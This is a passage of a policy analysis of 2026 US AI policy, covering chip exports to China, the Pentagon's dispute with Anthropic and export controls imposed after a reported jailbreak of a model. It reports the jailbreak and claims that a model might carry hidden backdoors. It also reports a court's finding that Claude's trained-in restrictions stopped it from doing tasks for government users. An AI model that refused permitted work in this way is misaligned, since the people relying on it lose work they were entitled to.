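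In December 2026, according to Primack, senior White House officials said that Trump's comments about buying a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models, "should be taken seriously". Cameron (2026) noted in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that Trump hadn't yet raised the idea with the company. Unlike Intel in 2025, Nvidia doesn't need federal money, so the government would need some other source of leverage.

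### Exporting an American package

On the day he signed the data center order, Trump also told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. A consortium of companies proposes a package that includes chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. If officials approve the package, the consortium can seek federal loans, guarantees, insurance against political risks and diplomatic help in winning a foreign customer. A health ministry abroad could then buy a working service from one seller instead of choosing each part itself and perhaps buying some from a Chinese supplier.

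The department runs the program through what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the "primary national gateway" for exports of American "Super Intelligence". In November 2026 the department picked 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and Palo Alto Networks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, is another. These choices suggest that officials take the "package" to mean ordinary business software at least as much as frontier models.

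The selected groups get priority when the government reviews their export applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Other help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026), so membership alone doesn't entitle a company to a loan. The program's cost will depend on how many loans and guarantees agencies grant.

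Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) objected in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program might approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. They wanted officials to use it as a tool of foreign policy. The objection is serious because a company like Microsoft needs little help reaching foreign governments. A federal guarantee would make more difference in a poor country where private lenders won't finance a data center. A list of 33 groups doesn't show whether the program will favor such cases.

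### Chip sales to China

Exports to friendly countries fit either the view that AI is a strategic industry or a looser belief that AGI would be a superweapon. Sales of advanced chips to China are harder to reconcile with these views, because China is the rival officials name when they call for a race.

In 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licenses for the most powerful AI chips bound for China, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker ones that complied. The Trump administration at first went further and stopped sales of one of those weaker chips, the H20, in April 2025, but it reversed the decision three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

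In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule for judging applications case by case, subject to conditions on security and on supply for American buyers, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

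The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which makes such a payment awkward to collect. The government's solution was to route the chips, which are made in Asia, through the United States on their way to China, so that it could charge a 25 percent tariff as they entered the US. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress on December 1, 2026 how he and Trump had settled the rate. Trump opened at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, according to the transcript that Cameron quotes. The percentage the Treasury receives does not change how useful a chip is to the Chinese military. In haggling over the rate, Trump treated the sales as a business opportunity, and Huang recalled that Trump had described them as an opportunity for the United States.

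#### How many chips

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

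Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, each with roughly half the computing power of a Blackwell chip. Together, these H200s have almost three times the computing power of Solstice, the machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips that the Energy Department planned as its largest for science. By this measure, the government was prepared to let Chinese companies buy far more computing power than the Energy Department was acquiring for its own scientists.

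Far fewer chips reached China than the US approved. US records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing issued its own import licenses case by case, and that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

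Nvidia's sales to China picked up in its third quarter, when it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation there, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. If the government received 25 percent of all these sales, it earned about $600 million.

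#### Commercial strategy or arming a rival

Huang and his allies in the administration defend the sales as a way to keep China dependent. They argue that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to improve Huawei's. A ban, they say, gives Huawei a protected home market whose profits could pay for chips that compete with Nvidia's everywhere else. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out this argument and notes that Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in it.

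Critics reply that Chinese laboratories lack computing power most, so each chip helps them catch up. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said of the earlier 15 percent deal that the government "shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the United States had to sustain its lead, and he called controls on chipmaking equipment crucial to it. His position is compatible with selling finished chips, since a country that can't make its own must keep buying, but he expressed more worry about China than Trump has in his remarks.

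Beijing's conduct weakens the argument that chip exports would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese officials deliberately limited imports to build up their own chip industry, evidently to avoid that dependence. The limits also weaken the critics' case somewhat, because China can't train models on chips it never receives. Still, the approvals show that American officials were willing to allow a lot of exports.

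The government kept back the best chips and sold only the second best, whereas no government in 1945 sold its rival even second-best equipment for enriching uranium. The chip sales could still fit the superweapon reading if a lead of one generation were decisive. But a laboratory can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity, and 580,000 is a large number.

#### The turn in November 2026

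Policy then tightened abruptly on November 15, when the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access. The rule closes a gap in the controls that let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries over the internet when they couldn't import them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, and this announcement hints at a disagreement inside the administration.

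Data centers that use advanced American chips now need a license to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared middlemen would divert them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the requirement for those five countries, though exporters must report the transactions. The rule therefore guards against China and also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in equipping data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

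The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Accepting a loss of that size for the country's most important chip company is better evidence of concern about China than any speech, and it is the strongest support in this field for the looser superweapon reading. The timing makes this evidence less clear, because officials also had political reasons to look strict. Huang had just resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence, and Congress was preparing to investigate chip smuggling.

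Two days after the announcement, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although its licenses still allowed it to. Huang returned as chief executive at Trump's urging, 11 days after resigning, and kept defending the sales in Congress. He told lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25 percent on Blackwell chips.

### Whether this counts as industrial policy

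Juhász and colleagues require an explicit aim in their definition and expect help to come with conditions. The forms of help differ a good deal on both points.

| Instrument | Aimed at AI? | What the company gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| **Permits and federal sites** | Yes | A very large investment; a lease, on federal land |
| **Power loans and orders** | Partly | Repayment of loans; little from the data centers that benefit |
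| **Write-off of equipment and research** | No, open to every industry | Nothing beyond the spending itself |
| **Chip factory credit** | Chips of all kinds | A factory in the United States |
| **Export program** | Yes | A full American package that passes review |
| **Intel stake** | Chips of all kinds | 9.9 percent of the company |
| **H200 sales to China** | Yes | 25 percent of the proceeds; enough supply for American buyers |

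A skeptic can object that the most valuable item, the write-off, isn't targeted. Congress wanted companies in general to invest more, and a trucking firm can write off its trucks just as Microsoft writes off its servers. If every tax break that helps an industry counts as industrial policy, the term loses its meaning. The same objection applies to general deregulation, because removing a rule for everyone doesn't favor anyone.

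The objection is correct about the write-off, even though data center owners are among those who benefit most from it. It is weaker against the permit order, because Juhász and colleagues count exemptions from particular regulations as a tool of industrial policy, and Trump wrote his exemptions for large AI data centers and the equipment that serves them. The export program is also aimed at a specific industry, as was the financial support that the Commerce Department was told to arrange.

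Without the write-off, the policy still meets the definition, but it is much harder to put a dollar figure on. A permit that arrives a year early could be worth more to a company than any loan in the table, or nothing if the project was waiting for a transformer anyway. The chip sales also differ from ordinary industrial policy, which would keep a strategic product from a rival. Trump instead licensed the sales and took a share, which is closer to how a government treats oil or timber.

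## When the government restricted models and companies

In 2026 the Trump administration twice restricted an American AI company, Anthropic, using powers that Congress had written mainly to address foreign threats. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. Each time, the government lost the use of software it valued. Together these actions are the strongest evidence for the superweapon reading, because officials who saw AI as an ordinary product would have had little reason to take either step.

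### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a contract clause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputed. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They let officials use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

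In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended those limits in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, which an AI system could assemble into a profile of each person. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

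The Pentagon held that the law already limits what soldiers may do and that a vendor should not add its own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that getting an exception would require calling the company in real time. A commander under missile attack could not wait for that call, so the Pentagon had a good practical objection. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits.

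Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

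The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national defense orders first, and it is the legal basis for DX ratings. Under the superweapon reading, we would expect the government to force a company to supply it if the company refused. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic is the closest a senior official is publicly known to have come to doing that. But he was threatening to override a contract term, and Anthropic would have kept its model, its staff and its other customers.

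The two threats look contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. They are consistent if the danger was the government's dependence on Anthropic, because a supplier that may refuse an order is a bigger problem when the customer can't do without it. The threats may also have been just two ways of pressing for the same clause.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for departments that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phaseout. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from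 Amazon, which sells it computing power and also works for the Pentagon.

Agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency that maintains nuclear warheads issued stop-work orders. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

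In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The designation also wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid that separately. If officials had really feared that Anthropic would sabotage the military through Claude, they would have had reason to worry about code that Claude wrote.

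### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What the Pentagon may do** | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
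| **Court** | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| **Ruling** | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Next step** | Appeal by the government expected | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin, who had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action in March, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that once it delivers a model it can't alter it, shut it down or read what soldiers type into it. To update Claude, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon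 and its cloud providers test before using.

The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It instead cited a lack of trust, pointing to what Michael had called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found their conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michael had written "I think we are very close here" when he sent Amodei new contract language on the morning after the formal designation.

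The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic openly trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The 2018 law covers the risk that a person will manipulate a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use, and Katsas found ample support for the view that Claude posed that risk.

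Katsas rejected the free speech claim because of the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Officials acted only when the negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorize the Pentagon's action, so she didn't need to decide the free speech question.

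The judges also gave different weight to the same incidents. Lin found that one set of refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

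Katsas's argument still holds despite the government's concession about backdoors. A model that nobody can alter may refuse an order because of its training, and an army has good reason to care about that. But testing before deployment would reveal many such refusals, and every leading company trains its models to refuse some requests. The contract clause set Anthropic apart from the companies that replaced it. The Pentagon was fighting over who decides how the military uses a model, a question that arises with any important supplier.

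Legal commentators split much as the courts did. Thayer (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) objected that the appeals court had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

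Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in late August that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling. Until a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law.

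The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, as the superweapon reading predicts, but ended up buying from competitors, as the procurement reading predicts. In his announcement, Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's other suppliers to boycott Anthropic, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. That order looks more like punishment, whether for Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin found, or for its refusal to sign.

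### A voluntary review before release

In April 2026, while the legal dispute continued, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It offered the model to selected organizations for cyberdefense through Project Glasswing. The government was eager to use it. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using the model.

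Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, created a review process for models of this kind. Under the text in the Federal Register, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and the government helps choose those partners.

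Suppose a company trains a model that can break into the software used by many electric utilities. The NSA studies the model for a month and warns the makers of that software. Utilities and banks then get early access and repair their systems, and the public gets the model last. This process gives defenders a head start, which helps most when a flaw is easy to fix once known.

Every step depends on the developer's consent. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, officials defined the category of covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also noted that a federal collection of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would be a target for attackers.

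The same briefing compared covered models to sensors, lasers and avionics. These have both civilian and military uses, and the United States and its partners already control their export under the Wassenaar Arrangement. This comparison is more modest than one to the atomic bomb, because private firms make and sell such equipment while governments watch who buys it.

The order moves policy somewhat toward the looser superweapon reading. Under the Pentagon's earlier plan, soldiers would get new models within 30 days after their public release. The government now hopes to see the most capable hacking models before the public does. But the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities. Officials who expected AGI to decide wars would also want to know how close a model was to doing AI research by itself, which the voluntary tests in Biden's memorandum covered.

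### The directive of June 12

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two closely related models. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to vetted groups. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world.

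The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had admitted British scientists. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. The NSA, which was using the latest Mythos, also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

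Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power over emerging technologies, which it has under a 2018 law.

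#### What set it off

The immediate cause of the export controls was a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found one that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic described the finding differently. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. The company also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able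 to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" and said it had brushed off the first calls. The official said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

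Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. Both could be true if Amazon reported its finding after the approval. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. They knew the subject well, though many had an interest in getting the models back. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to play down a flaw.

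If the officials' account is right, Lutnick acted partly because Anthropic seemed slow and uncooperative, which makes the directive weaker evidence of how dangerous he thought the models were. If Anthropic's account is right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a small finding. That would suggest either real alarm about what such models might do or a poor understanding of what the finding meant.

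The directive also divided opinion in Washington. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, supported it and wrote that some things matter more than a "pre-IPO valuation", according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models but thought this decision did not follow a consistent process free of favoritism.

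#### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a single company needs a license for something other companies may still do without one. The rule he cited covers military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but his letter covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, including civilians in countries such as Canada.

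It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that the department didn't already have that power.

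The government's best reply is that access alone lets a foreign laboratory copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original code from it. If that possibility doesn't count as handing over the technology, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't either.

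In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have controlled exports of model weights and given officials a much firmer legal basis for treating advanced models as sensitive technology. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned the rule that May and had to improvise thirteen months later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A software company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the supposed military intelligence risk in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

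### How the limits came off

On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the ban in a second letter, which allowed about 100 approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the organizations were American and operate or defend critical infrastructure. He credited the company with "significant progress" and with a promise to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations at any time.

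On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which cited the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The criteria include how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how easily someone could find and weaponize it (Quartz, 2026). The company promised designated government partners more early access to significantly more capable future models.

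That last promise is close to what Executive Order 14409 had asked developers to offer voluntarily. OpenAI made a similar concession the same week by releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such reviews shouldn't become the long-term default. Both companies knew what had happened to Fable 5, so their cooperation was less voluntary than the order's wording suggests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an ad hoc system, with the government's role in pre-release testing still unsettled.

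An ad hoc system can give officials a lot of power, because companies that don't know the limits have reason to ask permission. It is also unpredictable, and officials may lose that power if a court decides that remote access isn't an export.

### The September accord

The administration again turned to an agreement on September 29, when technology executives signed an accord at the White House. Compton reported that the accord was separate from the order renaming AI. It is unclear what the accord requires of its signatories or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public promise to consumers, but an accord of this kind does not by itself give the government the power to grant or withhold a license.

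The later compliance guidance from the federal "Super Intelligence" task force can influence companies, especially ones that sell to the government, but it can't create a legal duty that Congress hasn't authorized.

An Anthropic executive's signature appeared on Trump's renaming order that day, four days after the appeals court let the Pentagon keep excluding the company as a national security risk. The White House was evidently willing to treat Anthropic as a partner while its own lawyers defended the exclusion.

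### A weapon, or a dangerous product

The ban on foreign users is the feature that most resembles arms control, because states restrict access to weapons designs partly by nationality. But the Commerce Department has no general power to recall dangerous software from Americans, so it used export law, which works by restricting foreigners. Lutnick may have mainly wanted Fable 5 offline until someone fixed it, in which case the nationality rule reflects the statute more than his view of the model. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to take the model down within 90 minutes, which supports this interpretation because a takedown would have affected Americans too.

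Cyber risk alone can explain both the directive and the executive order. The order's tests measure hacking ability, and the directive followed a report about safeguards against hacking. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were defenders of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic's main technical concession was a filter against the reported jailbreak. Mayer Brown's lawyers offered a similarly narrow reading, that officials wanted to address these models' offensive cyber abilities and weren't claiming authority over AI models in general.

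The cyber explanation also accounts for the short limits. If a model can find unknown flaws, delaying it by a few weeks reduces the danger by giving defenders time to fix many of them. A longer delay helps less and starts to do harm, because defenders need the model too. Nextgov noted that Chinese open models were starting to show similar cyber abilities, so withholding an American model would soon protect nobody. A government with an atomic bomb wouldn't release it after a month, because a month of preparation wouldn't make the bomb less dangerous.

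The superweapon reading is plausible as a claim about the technology, since the ability to break into any network might be decisive in a war. But it is hard to reconcile with the government's conduct. After 18 days, officials let a private company offer the technology to the public again, relying on a filter the company had built itself, while the same Commerce Department was licensing advanced chips for China.

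The looser superweapon reading fits the evidence better, since it predicts close guarding and forceful action but not state ownership. In June 2026 the government showed it could take a leading model off the market in a few hours, which no American official had done before. Its tracking of companies was much weaker because it relied on volunteers. Its protection of the models lasted less than three weeks. No public order has classified a company's AI research, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted nuclear weapons information no matter who produced it.

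The Pentagon's break with Anthropic began over surveillance and autonomous weapons before Mythos was announced, so cyber risk can't explain it. The Pentagon's concern with controlling its vendors explains it better, and Trump's June memorandum extended that concern to every company whose AI the military depends on. But the Pentagon never applied its judgment of Anthropic consistently. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos until the Commerce Department's directive cut off its access, three months after Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

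## Why words and conduct might differ

Officials called AI the next Manhattan Project while federal spending on AI research was about 2 percent of what such a project would cost today. This mismatch has at least six possible explanations. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, so the record can provide evidence against one without weakening the others.

### Officials may not believe it

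An official who thought AGI would be a decisive weapon would give up trade, profits and openness to get it first. American officials gave up little. They licensed powerful chips for sale to China and encouraged companies to publish their models' weights, so perhaps they don't believe what they say. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly read the chip sales as a sign that the government "has not consistently adopted a racing posture".

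People who expect AGI soon can disagree about strategy. One of them might still sell China chips to keep its developers dependent on American suppliers. There is also some evidence that officials privately believe what they say. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Axios reporters who found Biden's senior aides "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from getting ahead in AI. The aides knew they were talking to journalists, so this isn't proof, but people who exaggerate for the public usually sound calmer off the record.

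Disbelief is a more plausible explanation for Trump's advisers, two of whom publicly dismissed imminent AGI in 2025. Even they believed in a race of some kind. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in May 2025 that the most important factor was whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, applied this argument to war, telling a House subcommittee that the country that most quickly and effectively integrates new technology into warfighting wins.

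All three were describing a general-purpose technology like electricity, which makes a country stronger through thousands of separate uses. An official with this view would want to sell AI abroad and put it on every soldier's computer, but would see no point in a national AGI project. That official could still be sincere in calling for "dominance".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, explains why conduct often can't show whether officials believe in superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he points out that people who regard superintelligence as a fantasy still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology. They will therefore support some of the same measures as believers. Conduct would be evidence of belief only if officials accepted a loss too large for an ordinary trade strategy to justify.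 The best candidate so far is the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which one bank expected to cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars.

### Private investors already pay

Officials who believe in AGI may have spent little on it because they thought private investment was enough. If investors are already paying for AGI, public money adds little, and the government only needs to be able to take control later. A government that reasoned this way would increase its power over the companies and let them cover the costs.

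Writers on "soft nationalization" expect the government's words and conduct to differ. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, calls comparisons with a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive" because the industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding. It predicts the government will gradually tighten its control as AI becomes more important to national security.

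The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, divides the move toward state control into stages. Officials first seek visibility through reporting rules and model tests. They next require permission for some training runs and releases, and then integrate companies into government operations, with classified development work and priority access to chips and power. The state would seize a company only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The essay names four events that could speed up the process: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

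The essay concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States. As evidence, it notes that Anthropic placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to help with cyber operations against China, and that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. Several AI executives also reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to their models, regardless of the voluntary rules.

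Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, gives a reason for officials to work this way. In his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, co-written with Horowitz, he describes AI as a technology the US government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The government therefore has to create leverage over the companies through contracts, security partnerships and the rapid hiring of several rivals.

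This explanation fits 2026 much better than 2025, when Trump dropped Biden's requirement that developers report on their most powerful models. Even in 2026, the order on frontier models ruled out mandatory licensing, and the June export directive lasted only 18 days.

"Soft nationalization" is also a loose term. Aircraft makers have security clearances, federal inspectors and military customers, but few people would call Boeing half nationalized. The term is informative only if the controls keep tightening as models improve. If officials agreed that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold and still let its developer decide alone when to release it, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

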